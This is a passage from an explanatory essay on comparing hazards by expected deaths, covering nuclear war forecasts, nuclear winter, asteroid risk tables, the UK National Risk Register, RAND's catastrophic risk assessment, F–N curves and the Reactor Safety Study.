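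If the risk is constant, a probability *p* over *T* years converts to a yearly probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*). Participants answered between March and May 2024, almost 21 years before the start of 2045.

The experts' 5 percent probability over 21 years is equivalent to a constant annual probability of 1 − 0.95^(1/21) = 0.00244, or 0.244 percent. Each such war kills at least 10 million people, so expected deaths are at least 0.00244 × 10 million, or about 24,000 a year.

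The superforecasters' annual probability is 1 − 0.99^(1/21) = 0.00048, or 0.048 percent. This implies at least about 4,800 expected deaths a year, a fifth of the experts' figure.

The same calculation works for the lower and upper ends of the middle half of each group's answers.

| Group | Chance by 2045: median | Middle half of answers | Minimum deaths per year: median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
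| Experts | 5 percent | 1–18.5 percent | 24,000 | 4,800–97,000 |
| Superforecasters | 1 percent | 0.15–2.3 percent | 4,800 | 700–11,000 |
| Public | 10 percent | 1–35 percent | 50,000 | 4,800–200,000 |

Experts disagreed with one another more than the median expert disagreed with the median superforecaster. The 75th-percentile expert forecast implies 20 times as many deaths as the 25th-percentile forecast, which matches the median superforecaster's.

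These estimates are minimums because they count each war as exactly 10 million deaths and leave out all smaller wars. At Rodriguez's estimate of 51 million deaths per war, the median forecasts imply about 124,000 deaths a year for the experts and 24,000 for the superforecasters. Williams and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme forecasts cannot distort it, but the mean of the experts' forecasts would almost certainly be well above 5 percent.

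An earlier tournament by the same institute shows how much the minimum depends on the size of war forecasters are asked about. In 2022, it asked 169 forecasters about various catastrophes, including whether nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10 percent, or about 780 million people (Forecasting Research Institute, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*). The experts' median answers work out to about 0.11 percent a year, and the superforecasters' to between 0.05 and 0.06 percent. Multiplying by 780 million gives at least 860,000 expected deaths a year for the experts and at least 400,000 for the superforecasters.

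The superforecasters' answers from the two surveys are hard to reconcile. A war that kills 780 million people also kills 10 million, so a toll of 10 million or more should be at least as likely. Yet the superforecasters of 2022 gave the larger catastrophe a slightly higher yearly probability than those of 2024 gave the smaller one. The groups and dates varied, which may explain part of the difference. The mismatch also suggests that a forecast of a fraction of a percent is too rough to multiply by hundreds of millions of deaths with much confidence.

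Disagreements about nuclear policy do not seem to explain the gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2024 survey. Williams and colleagues asked both groups whether deterrence is robust, whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, whether total disarmament is a good goal and whether nuclear energy spreads weapons. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in statistical terms.

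The groups were also fairly close on events that could easily happen. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 19 percent. For Iran acquiring nuclear weapons, the figures were 25 and 30 percent. The groups disagreed more about very unlikely events. The experts gave a 1 percent chance of an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.05 percent. For a launch by a country that wrongly believes it is under attack, the figures were 1.3 and 0.1 percent. Some experts may use 1 percent to mean "very unlikely", whereas superforecasters are used to distinguishing 1 percent from 0.05 percent.

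That does not show that the superforecasters are right. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions whose answers were known within one to six months, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over 20 years. Experts know the subject better, but people who already worry about nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The questions about 2030 will probably not show which group is right, because if no accidental explosion happens, both 1 percent and 0.05 percent will look reasonable.

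### Famine after a nuclear war

Rodriguez's estimate of 51 million deaths counts only direct deaths. A nuclear war could also cause a famine in much the same way as a large asteroid impact, except that smoke from burning cities, rather than dust, would cool the climate. This cooling is called nuclear winter. Rodriguez (2019), in *How bad would nuclear winter caused by a US-Russia nuclear exchange be?*, estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would produce 13 to 67 million tonnes of smoke, lowering average temperatures by 1.6 to 4.2 °C and rainfall by 9 to 24 percent.

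In Rethink Priorities' *Updated estimates of the severity of a nuclear war*, she also corrected the estimated average amount of smoke from 20 to 30 million tonnes, partly to include fires from strikes on military targets in and around large cities. The estimated chance that a war would produce more than 50 million tonnes, her threshold for a severe nuclear winter, rose from just under 1 percent to about 11 percent.

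Xia and colleagues (2022) simulated the effect of such smoke on the world's food supply. According to *Responding to a nuclear attack*, an online encyclopaedia article, a war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 to 47 million tonnes of smoke would starve 4 to 40 percent of humanity. A war between the United States and Russia could kill 80 to 85 percent. More than 90 percent of the deaths would be in countries that took no part in the war.

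A rough calculation combines these results with Rodriguez's. Her threshold of 50 million tonnes of smoke is close to the 47 million at which 40 percent of humanity, or about 3.1 billion people, would starve. An 11 percent chance of 3.1 billion deaths adds an average of 340 million deaths per war to the 51 million direct ones. With a 0.38 percent chance of war each year, expected deaths rise from about 190,000 to 1.5 million a year. This estimate leaves out the famines that smaller amounts of smoke would cause.

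Some participants in the 2024 survey gave low probabilities because they thought that killing 10 million people would take an extensive war with attacks on major cities. But if 5 million tonnes of smoke would starve 4 percent of humanity, about 310 million people, a much smaller war would kill more than 10 million through famine.

Scientists have disagreed about nuclear winter since the 1980s, including about how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. Rodriguez's calculations assume that the research predicting nuclear winter is correct, and she warned that the expected harm could shrink substantially if it is not. If the smoke did not cause a famine, the estimate would return to 190,000 deaths a year, about an eighth of the total with famine.

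## Putting unlike hazards in one table

Police and hospitals count most road deaths, but estimates of deaths from asteroids and nuclear war rest on models and judgement. A table of expected deaths puts these numbers in one column, where they look like the same kind of figure.

### The 2010 table

The National Research Council included a table of this kind in its 2010 review to compare Harris's estimate of 91 asteroid deaths a year with more familiar dangers. *Competing Catastrophes*, a Scientific American article about the table, includes a row for firearms accidents that is missing from the National Academies' online text. The version below groups the rows by the evidence behind them.

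| Cause | Deaths per year, worldwide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shark attacks | 3–7 | Reported deaths |
| Firearms accidents | 2,500 | Presumably reported deaths |
| Traffic accidents | 1.2 million | Reported deaths, with an allowance for gaps |
| HIV/AIDS | 2.1 million | Reported deaths, with an allowance for gaps |
| Earthquakes | 36,000 | Average of reported deaths, 1970–2009 |
| Malaria | 1 million | Statistical attribution |
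| Air pollution | 2 million | Statistical attribution |
| Tobacco | 5 million | Statistical attribution |
| Asteroids | 91 | Model |

Shark attack deaths can be identified individually. Tobacco deaths are harder to identify because a smoker's heart attack looks like anyone else's, so researchers estimate how many deaths would not have happened without smoking. The committee warned that attributing individual deaths to malaria or tobacco is far less reliable than attributing them to sharks. Its note does not classify air pollution, but the same difficulty applies. If a smoker in a polluted city dies of heart disease, the death may count towards both tobacco and air pollution, so adding the rows together could count it twice.

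The earthquake row depends on the choice of years. A single earthquake that kills 200,000 people adds 5,000 a year to a 40-year average. Forty years is too short to include most disasters that happen once in several centuries, whereas the asteroid model covers far rarer ones. Averaging the deaths recorded between 1970 and 2009, as the committee did for earthquakes, would have given zero for asteroids. The earthquake row would probably have been higher than 36,000 if the committee had added rare earthquakes that could strike today's largest cities, as the asteroid model includes rare impacts.

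Asteroids' rank in the table also depends on which estimate the committee chose. They rank far below firearms accidents at the 91 deaths a year it used, but would have ranked above them at Chapman and Morrison's older figure of 3,000.

Asteroids still rank between sharks and earthquakes whichever estimate one uses. The top of Chapman and Morrison's range, 15,000 deaths a year, is less than half the earthquake figure, and the estimate of 91 is 13 times the highest figure for sharks. The committee recommended this kind of average only for order-of-magnitude comparisons such as this one.

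### The missing row for climate change

The draft table had one more row, which gave the World Health Organization (WHO) figure of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change. The steering committee removed the row before publication. According to a note under the final table, the committee did not think a reliable estimate was available, "among other reasons".

Boslough, who sat on one of the review's panels, wanted the row kept. In his dissent in the review's appendix, *Minority Opinion* (Boslough, 2010), he writes that the committee removed the row for two reasons. It was wary that a debate about climate change would distract readers from asteroids, and it considered the climate figure irrelevant to the asteroid threat.

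Boslough called the first reason inappropriate, because a scientific report should not drop data to avoid political controversy. He called the second wrong. About half of the 91 deaths come from impacts above the catastrophe threshold, which would kill mainly by changing the climate. Of the causes in the draft, only asteroids and climate change could harm people abruptly and worldwide, regardless of how they live. Both are partly preventable, but only through international cooperation.

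Boslough also compared the chances of a global catastrophe before 2100. Assuming that it would take a 3-kilometre asteroid to cause one, he put the chance from asteroids at zero, because Harris had told him that astronomers had found all of them (long-period comets aside). If 1.5 kilometres is enough, about 30 candidates remained undiscovered, and the chance that one of them would hit was 0.0005 percent. For climate change, he cited models that gave a 2 percent chance of warming by 8 °C and more than a 20 percent chance of warming by 4 °C. Using the lower threshold for each hazard (1.5 kilometres and 4 °C), he concluded that a climate catastrophe was 40,000 times as likely as an asteroid one.

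That ratio now looks too high. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, put the chance of warming above 4 °C at less than 1 percent. If their figure covers the same period, the ratio falls below 2,000, which still puts climate change far ahead.

Members of the committee gave Scientific American somewhat different accounts of the decision. Irwin Shapiro, the chair, did not recall any discussion of human-caused climate change. He had worried about "apples–oranges" comparisons between figures from real statistics and figures from assumptions, some of them shaky. Michael A'Hearn, another member, said that a majority had doubted the predictions of climate deaths, not climate change itself, and that some had also feared the topic would be a distraction. He would have kept only discrete events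 with identifiable victims, and he had doubts about including air pollution and possibly tobacco.

Boslough replied that A'Hearn's rule would exclude asteroids as well. After a large impact, people would die of hunger, cold or violence, and no death certificate would mention an asteroid. His objection is strong. The committee admitted that the uncertainties in the asteroid model were hard to determine, so it could not consistently reject the climate row for being uncertain and keep the asteroid row.

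There were better reasons for caution than the ones the committee gave. The epidemiologist Tony McMichael, who made the estimate for the WHO, told Scientific American that it measured the deaths climate change was already causing in 2000 and was not a prediction. It covered only deaths from malaria, malnutrition, diarrhoeal disease and floods. Its malaria deaths were therefore already included in the million in the table's malaria row.

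The climate figure also left out future catastrophes, which account for about half of the asteroid figure. This omission could be large, since a 1 percent chance, spread over 90 years, of a disaster that kills a billion people would add about 110,000 deaths a year. Boslough therefore called the climate figure of 150,000 a lower bound. He called the asteroid figure of 91 an upper bound because Harris had assumed a low catastrophe threshold, and a footnote could have explained both points.

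Harris supported Boslough's right to dissent and agreed with much of what he wrote, but regretted that the argument drew attention away from the review's main findings. In a 2008 conference poster, the two had rated the threat from climate change as more than a thousand times greater than the threat from asteroids. The ratio of 150,000 to 91 is about 1,650.

### The planet's risk and one person's risk

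A yearly death toll for the whole world gives little information about any one person's risk. Dividing it by the world's population and multiplying by the average lifespan in years converts it to a lifetime risk.

*Harris on Terrorism and Asteroid Risks* compares the lifetime risks of dying from international terrorism and from an asteroid impact, assuming a population of 6 billion and an 80-year life. International terrorism killed about 1,000 people a year between 1997 and 2004, including the victims of the September 11 attacks, which gives a risk of about 1 in 75,000. Without September 11, the average was about 600 deaths a year and the risk was about 1 in 120,000. For asteroids, Harris started from the 1,300 deaths a year in the 2003 NASA study, which gives a risk of about 1 in 60,000. Allowing for the asteroids that astronomers had already found lowered it to about 1 in 100,000.

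Harris wrote that an insurer should charge about the same premium for terrorism as for impacts. The insurer would pay out a little on terrorism every year, but a large enough impact would leave nobody to pay.

Both of his figures are the chance that one person dies of the hazard. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) compares figures in two different units, the chance that an asteroid over 140 metres across hits the Earth anywhere and the chance that a particular person experiences an event such as a lightning strike or a car crash.

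Six undergraduates did the calculation as a semester project. They generated 5 million imaginary near-Earth objects from a model of the real population and used a NASA service to compute their orbits over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. Astronomers had found 10,502 real objects this large by mid-2023, and the average estimate was that these were 46 percent of the total, so the researchers estimated a total of 22,800. Multiplying that total by the chance per object gives 9.1 impacts per 100,000 years, or about one every 11,000 years.

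With only three hits, chance affects the estimate a good deal. Two hits would have given 6 impacts per 100,000 years, and four would have given 12. Two other recent studies found about 4 impacts per 100,000 years, and the National Research Council's table gives about 3 (one every 30,000 years).

Over the world's average lifespan of 71 years, a rate of 9.1 per 100,000 years gives a 1 in 155 chance that such an asteroid hits somewhere on Earth. Lightning strikes about 277 people a year in the United States, which had some 320 million people in the period studied, so an American's lifetime chance of being struck is about 1 in 16,000. The impact is about 100 times as likely. The impact rate is uncertain, but even a rate of 4 per 100,000 years gives a 1 in 350 chance, still much higher than the lightning risk.

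The ranking changes completely when both hazards have the same unit. In events per year, lightning strikes 277 Americans while an asteroid of this size hits the Earth 0.000091 times, so the strikes are about 3 million times as frequent. Comparing deaths also puts lightning first. At Boslough's figure of about 100 deaths a year from asteroids, among 8 billion people, the lifetime risk for one person is:

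100 ÷ 8 billion × 71 = 0.00000089, or about 1 in 1.1 million

Lightning kills about 28 Americans a year, which gives a lifetime risk of about 1 in 163,000. An American is about seven times as likely to die from lightning as from an asteroid impact.

The next table does the same for several other events in Nugent and colleagues' data. The middle column uses the formula 1 − e^(−*fT*) with a 71-year lifetime. The asteroid row combines Nugent and colleagues' impact rate for objects over 140 metres with Boslough's death toll, which covers objects of every size.

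| Event | Chance that it happens in 71 years | One person's chance of dying of it |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact, world | 1 in 155 (anywhere on Earth) | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning, Denmark | 1 in 67 (to one person) | 1 in 720 |
| Elephant attack, Nepal | 1 in 14,000 (to one person) | 1 in 21,000 |
| Lightning strike, United States | 1 in 16,000 (to one person) | 1 in 163,000 |
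| Animal bite treated for rabies, United States | 1 in 6.5 (to one person) | 1 in 960,000 |
| Collapse of a hole dug in sand, United States | 1 in 760,000 (to one person) | 1 in 1.3 million |

The asteroid is more likely than every other hazard except the bites and carbon monoxide (middle column), but it is about as dangerous as a hole on the beach (right-hand column).

The calculated risk also depends on the population chosen. Elephants kill about 18 people a year in Nepal. That is a lifetime risk of 1 in 21,000 among 27 million Nepalis, but about 1 in 6 million averaged over the whole world. Even a national average hides differences in risk between people. The average victim of a collapsing sand hole was 12 years old, and adults who don't dig holes run almost no risk.

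News reports of the study confused the chance that an asteroid hits Earth with the chance that one kills a particular person. ScienceAlert told readers that they were more likely to be killed by an asteroid than by rabies. Rabies kills about five of 340 million Americans a year, a lifetime risk of about 1 in 960,000, which is slightly higher than the 1 in 1.1 million for asteroids. The asteroid figure is so uncertain that the two risks are best treated as equal. Rabies is also much more dangerous in countries where people bitten by dogs cannot get the vaccine.

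Gizmodo's *Very Important Study Calculates Your Chance of Being Killed by an Asteroid* reported that an asteroid impact, if one occurred, would be more likely to kill you than contracting rabies, but the rabies figure came from people treated after a bite. In Nugent and colleagues' data, 800,000 Americans a year sought this treatment, and only about 1 in 160,000 of them died. Almost everyone who develops rabies dies of it. An average of 100 asteroid deaths a year implies a million or two deaths per impact, or one person in several thousand, so an impact is deadlier than a treated bite but far less deadly than rabies.

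Nugent and colleagues chose their unit to help people who wonder whether they will live to see a large impact. Such an event would be historic, and people around the world would watch it and be affected by it even if it killed few of them. The researchers also wanted to avoid averaging impacts that might kill nobody with impacts that might kill everyone. Other planetary disasters, such as a supervolcano eruption, would have matched the unit better, but the researchers rejected them as comparisons because only specialists have a feeling for how often they happen.

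Their method answers the question they asked, but a person deciding what to fear, or a government working out how many lives it could save, needs the table's other column.

### The UK's National Risk Register

Governments planning for many hazards seldom rank them by expected deaths. The British government's National Risk Register is a public version of a classified assessment. The current edition, issued in July 2026, covers 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), each risk gets a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, meaning the harm it would do.

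The likelihood score covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for deliberate attacks, because the threat of attack changes faster.

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2 percent |
| 2 | 0.2–1 percent |
| 3 | 1–5 percent |
| 4 | 5–25 percent |
| 5 | Over 25 percent |

The impact score runs from minor (1) to catastrophic (5) and covers seven dimensions. Deaths are part of one, human welfare. The others are essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment.

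Both scores describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the risk that remains after planners discard highly unlikely ones. Before the current edition, officials agreed on the scenario and the Cabinet Office then sent departments a spreadsheet to fill in with its likelihood and impacts, according to an internal document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

Planners need this kind of scenario to work out how many hospital beds or water tankers to prepare, but the likelihood then applies to that scenario and not to the hazard as a whole. The register puts the likelihood of a future pandemic at 5 to 25 percent, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. According to GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, the UK Health Security Agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25 percent. Both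 assessments cover the next five years. The estimates may differ because the two bodies have different pandemics in mind, and a mild one is more likely than a severe one.

A pandemic and a failure of the water supply both score 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood in the 2026 edition, but they would not necessarily kill similar numbers of people. A risk's impact score depends mainly on its worst dimensions. The government raised the impact score for water supply failure to 5 after further analysis of its effects on essential services.

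The scale has other flaws. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, plots attacks and accidents on one chart for "like-for-like comparison", but it rates the chance of an attack over two years and of an accident over five. An attack with a 4 percent chance over two years scores 3. If the danger stayed constant, its chance over five years would be almost 10 percent, which would score 4. The lowest band has no lower limit, so an event with a chance of 1 in 600 gets the same score as one with a chance of 1 in 6 million.

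At Nugent and colleagues' rate, the chance that an asteroid over 140 metres hits Earth in five years is about 0.05 percent, and the chance that one hits Britain is much lower. The 2025 edition does not list asteroids in its contents. Discarding highly unlikely scenarios removes the impacts that account for nearly all the expected deaths in Chapman and Morrison's calculation.

Climate change has no score of its own either. The government classes it as a chronic risk, along with antibiotic resistance and the effects of artificial intelligence, and assesses these separately from sudden emergencies. Heatwaves and floods are in the register, and the departments responsible for them have to show how climate change makes them worse. This avoids the attribution problem that divided the American committee, but it gives no direct comparison between climate change and a pandemic.

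COVID-19 exposed a weakness in relying on a single scenario. Until 2023 the published register based its pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for influenza would also work for other respiratory diseases. The government has since begun to use several varied scenarios when it assesses a risk.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) criticised Britain for planning for one emergency at a time. A power cut can shut down water pumps and telephone networks, and a hostile state could attack several systems together. Scores for separate risks do not show how likely such combinations are. Suppose a power failure and a water failure each have a 4 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.16 percent, which scores 1 for likelihood. If every power failure cuts off the water, the chance of both is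 4 percent, which scores 3. The register partly addresses this problem by including 8 linked scenarios and advising people to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share.

### RAND's assessment for the United States

In 2022 the US Congress required the government to assess global catastrophic risks, and the Department of Homeland Security commissioned RAND to do it. Willis and colleagues examined six hazards and chose not to centre their work on multiplying probability by consequence.

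| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | About 300 m: every 100,000 years; about 3 km: every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; global effects uncertain |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80 percent this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
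| Pandemics | No single figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for laboratory accidents or engineered diseases |
| Climate change | Above 4 °C: under 1 percent | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The supervolcano rate, 6.7 eruptions per 100,000 years, can be compared with the asteroid impact rate used by Nugent and colleagues, although they avoided this comparison. Both rates are for the whole planet, and such eruptions are about three quarters as frequent as the impacts.

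Willis and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards by probability, for two reasons. For several, the evidence is too thin to estimate a probability with confidence, and they doubted that surveying experts would help much with new or poorly understood hazards. The hazards also arise in such different ways that such a ranking "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they described how each catastrophe could unfold, so that officials could see which steps are well understood and where to intervene.

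They also rejected deaths as the only measure, because a disaster that killed comparatively few people could still destroy a society's government. They added damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. Their scale for deaths has four steps: millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, and billions or more. These steps suit global catastrophes, but a typical earthquake and an asteroid strike that killed 2 million people would both fall in the lowest one.

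Boslough had argued the opposite in 2010, that putting the figures side by side was the only objective way to help policymakers divide money according to the threat. RAND's approach gives an official with a fixed budget less to go on. The closest thing to a ranking in the report is a chart on which the researchers used their judgement to place the hazards by the quality of the evidence and by how far the harm would spread. They recommend detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and more research where it is not. To divide research money between volcanoes and artificial intelligence, an official who follows that advice still needs at least a rough idea of how likely each catastrophe is.

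## What an average leaves out

A hazard that kills exactly 100 people every year and one that kills 100 million about once in a million years both average 100 deaths a year. A planner who valued each prevented death at $1 million could justify spending up to $100 million a year to eliminate either one.

With the steady hazard, the planner could soon see from death records whether the money was working, for example if a new safety rule cut deaths from 100 a year to 60. With the rare hazard, a century of spending would cost $10 billion, and there is a 99.99 percent chance that nothing would have happened in that century even without the programme. The planner could judge whether the programme was worth having only by using a model.

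The preparations would differ too. Hospitals can cope with a steady 100 deaths a year, but no health service could cope with 100 million at once. A planner preparing for the rare hazard would spend more on prevention, food reserves and plans for restoring a government.

### F–N curves

An F–N curve keeps the information that the average discards by plotting the frequency (F) of events that kill N or more people against N. For the steady hazard, the curve stays level at once a year up to 100 deaths and then drops to zero. For the rare hazard, it stays level at one in a million per year up to 100 million deaths.

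The area under the curve equals the expected deaths per year. An event that kills 10 people counts once towards F(1), once towards F(2) and so on up to F(10), which makes ten times in all. Adding up the whole curve therefore counts every death exactly once:

expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

For the two hazards above, the areas are rectangles of 100 × 1 and 100 million × 0.000001, and both come to 100.

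Most hazards produce events of many sizes. Suppose a type of accident kills 10 people once a year, 100 people once every 10 years and 10,000 people once every 1,000 years. Each size contributes 10 deaths a year, for a total of 30, which is also the area under the curve.

| Deaths (N) | Events per year that kill N or more | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.101 | 10 × 1.101 = 11.01 |
| 11–100 | 0.101 | 90 × 0.101 = 9.09 |
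| 101–10,000 | 0.001 | 9,900 × 0.001 = 9.90 |
| Total | | 30 |

Analysts usually draw F–N curves on logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. On ordinary scales, the curve for the rare hazard would be a million times as wide as the one for the steady hazard. But on logarithmic scales, the area under a curve is no longer proportional to expected deaths, so the long, low right-hand end can look unimportant even when it accounts for most of them.

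### Limit lines

Some regulators draw a line on the graph and expect a hazardous site's curve to stay below it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), starts from a single point. Under its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year.

That limit came from a political decision. After reports on the danger from the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE applies the limit directly only to major industrial sites and warns that it may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

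A regulator has to choose a slope to turn the point into a line. With a slope of −1 on the logarithmic graph, an accident with ten times the deaths has to be ten times rarer. Extending the British point at this slope gives a limit of one in 50,000 per year for accidents that kill 500 or more.

The Netherlands uses a steeper line for industrial sites. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an online textbook chapter, gives the formula:

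F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N²

The Dutch line falls a hundredfold in yearly frequency for each tenfold increase in deaths. It is set at one in 100,000 per year for 10 or more deaths and one in 10 million for 100 or more. At 50 deaths it is one in 2.5 million, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure of one in 5,000. But the two have different uses. The British figure marks what is intolerable, and operators below it still have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Dutch line is a reference value, which local authorities may exceed if they give reasons.

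Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. This is partly because the result depends only on the point where the FN-curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it.

Suppose the limit is the line F = 1/N, meaning that accidents killing N or more people may happen at most 1/N times a year. At one invented plant, an accident that kills 100 people happens 0.011 times a year. The plant fails because the limit at 100 deaths is 0.01, and its expected deaths are 1.1 a year. A second invented plant's curve runs exactly along the line from 1 death to 1,000. It passes, although its expected deaths are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 a year.

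The inconsistency appears when a regulator considers two systems together, because systems that are each just tolerable can become comfortably tolerable. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with the same line. One system kills 10 people 0.1 times a year and the other kills 100 people 0.01 times a year, so each just meets its limit. The combined limit is the sum of the two, 2/N. In the combined system, accidents that kill 10 or more people happen 0.11 times a year, which is only 55 percent of the limit of 0.2.

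If the regulator kept the original line for the combined system, the system would instead fail, because its frequency of 0.11 would exceed the limit of 0.1. An operator could then change the verdict by presenting one site as two.

Evans and Verlander recommended choosing the option with the least average harm instead. Regulators would then be using an average again, but they would still have to decide whether a death in a large accident counts for more than a death in a small one.

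The Dutch Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences proposed a formula that does give large accidents extra weight. It adds three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly toll varies, to the expected deaths:

expected deaths + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 100 × β

Here β is a policy factor that ranges from 0.01, for a risk people do not choose and gain nothing from, to 100, for mountain climbing.

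For the hazard that kills exactly 100 people a year, the standard deviation is zero and the left-hand side is 100. For the hazard that kills 100 million once in a million years, the standard deviation is 100 million × √0.000001, or 100,000, and the left-hand side is about 300,000. With β set at 1, the steady hazard just meets the limit, while the rare one is about 3,000 times the limit.

Dutch policy is inconsistent about how to weigh large accidents. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis on risk regulation, points out that the limits on industrial risk give them extra weight, whereas the cost–benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally.

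### Reactors and meteorites

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how dangerous nuclear power stations were. About 50 were running, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so there were no accidents to count. The commission paid for a three-year study under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

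Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the breakdown of one safety system and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Together they give a probability for each path to an accident.

The team put the chance that a reactor core would melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most meltdowns would kill nobody soon afterwards, because early deaths would require a large release of radioactivity while the wind was blowing towards many people. The team calculated the effects of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. The worst would kill 3,300 people and had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor per year.

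The executive summary set the results for 100 reactors, the number expected by about 1980, beside other dangers in the United States.

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Explosion | Once in 16 years | Once in 120 years |
| Toxic gas | Once in 100 years | Once in 1,000 years |
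| Tornado | Once in 5 years | Very small |
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Meteorite | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 million years |
| 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 million years |

The reactors had the same odds as meteorites. The summary also included F–N curves and concluded that other accidents and disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than the reactors to kill large numbers of people.

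These comparisons counted only early deaths, those within about a year, because the study had no figures for the long-term effects of fires or explosions. But a reactor accident would kill mainly through cancer. According to another table in the summary, an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year would cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades, or about 5,000 in 30 years. The same accident would cause fewer than 10 early deaths, since the study put the chance of 10 or more at one in 3 million.

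The meteorite row also left out a good deal, because it covered only strikes on American population centres. Morrison and colleagues later calculated that an impact large enough to starve a quarter of humanity happens about once in 500,000 years. Such impacts alone would kill at least 1,000 Americans at twice the rate estimated for all meteorites in 1975.

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and a large advance on earlier work. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the margins of error were "greatly understated".

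One reason was common-cause failure. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a one in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If both depend on a power cable that fails one time in 1,000, that chance rises to about one in 900. Lewis and colleagues thought the study had handled such shared weaknesses badly. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But the team had not counted operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make the estimates too high.

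Margins of error affect the average as well as the confidence one can place in it. Suppose the best estimate for an accident is one in a million per year, and the true figure is equally likely to be five times higher or five times lower. The average of 5 and 0.2 is 2.6, so the probability to use in an expected-deaths calculation is 2.6 in a million. If the factor is a hundred instead of five, the average is about 50 in a million. An analyst who understates the uncertainty will usually understate the expected deaths too, even with a correct central estimate.

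Lewis and colleagues called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". The summary gave too little attention to uncertainty and to effects other than early deaths, and people had misused it in arguments about nuclear power. Lewis told the NRC that it read as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been attached to the study.

The NRC accepted the findings. In a policy statement of 18 January 1979, it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. The NRC's press release had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" when it came out. The NRC still wanted its staff to use the method where they had enough data.

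The power industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed with the reviewers about the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by less than a factor of four.

In March 1979, two months after the withdrawal, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the study's estimate, the chance of a meltdown in the three and a half years since publication was under 2 percent, even if 100 reactors had been running. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, but it counts against EPRI's view that the estimate was too pessimistic. The study did much better at identifying how an accident would happen. According to an NRC history, the study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both played a part at Three Mile Island.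 Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities did not reflect these findings. The accident revived interest in the study.

### Heavy tails

Rasmussen's team had no accidents to average. Even a long record can give a badly wrong average if the hazard has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. One example is a hazard whose events become ten times rarer each time they become ten times deadlier.

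| Deaths per event | How often | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Every year | 100 |
| 1,000 | Once in 10 years | 100 |
| 10,000 | Once in 100 years | 100 |
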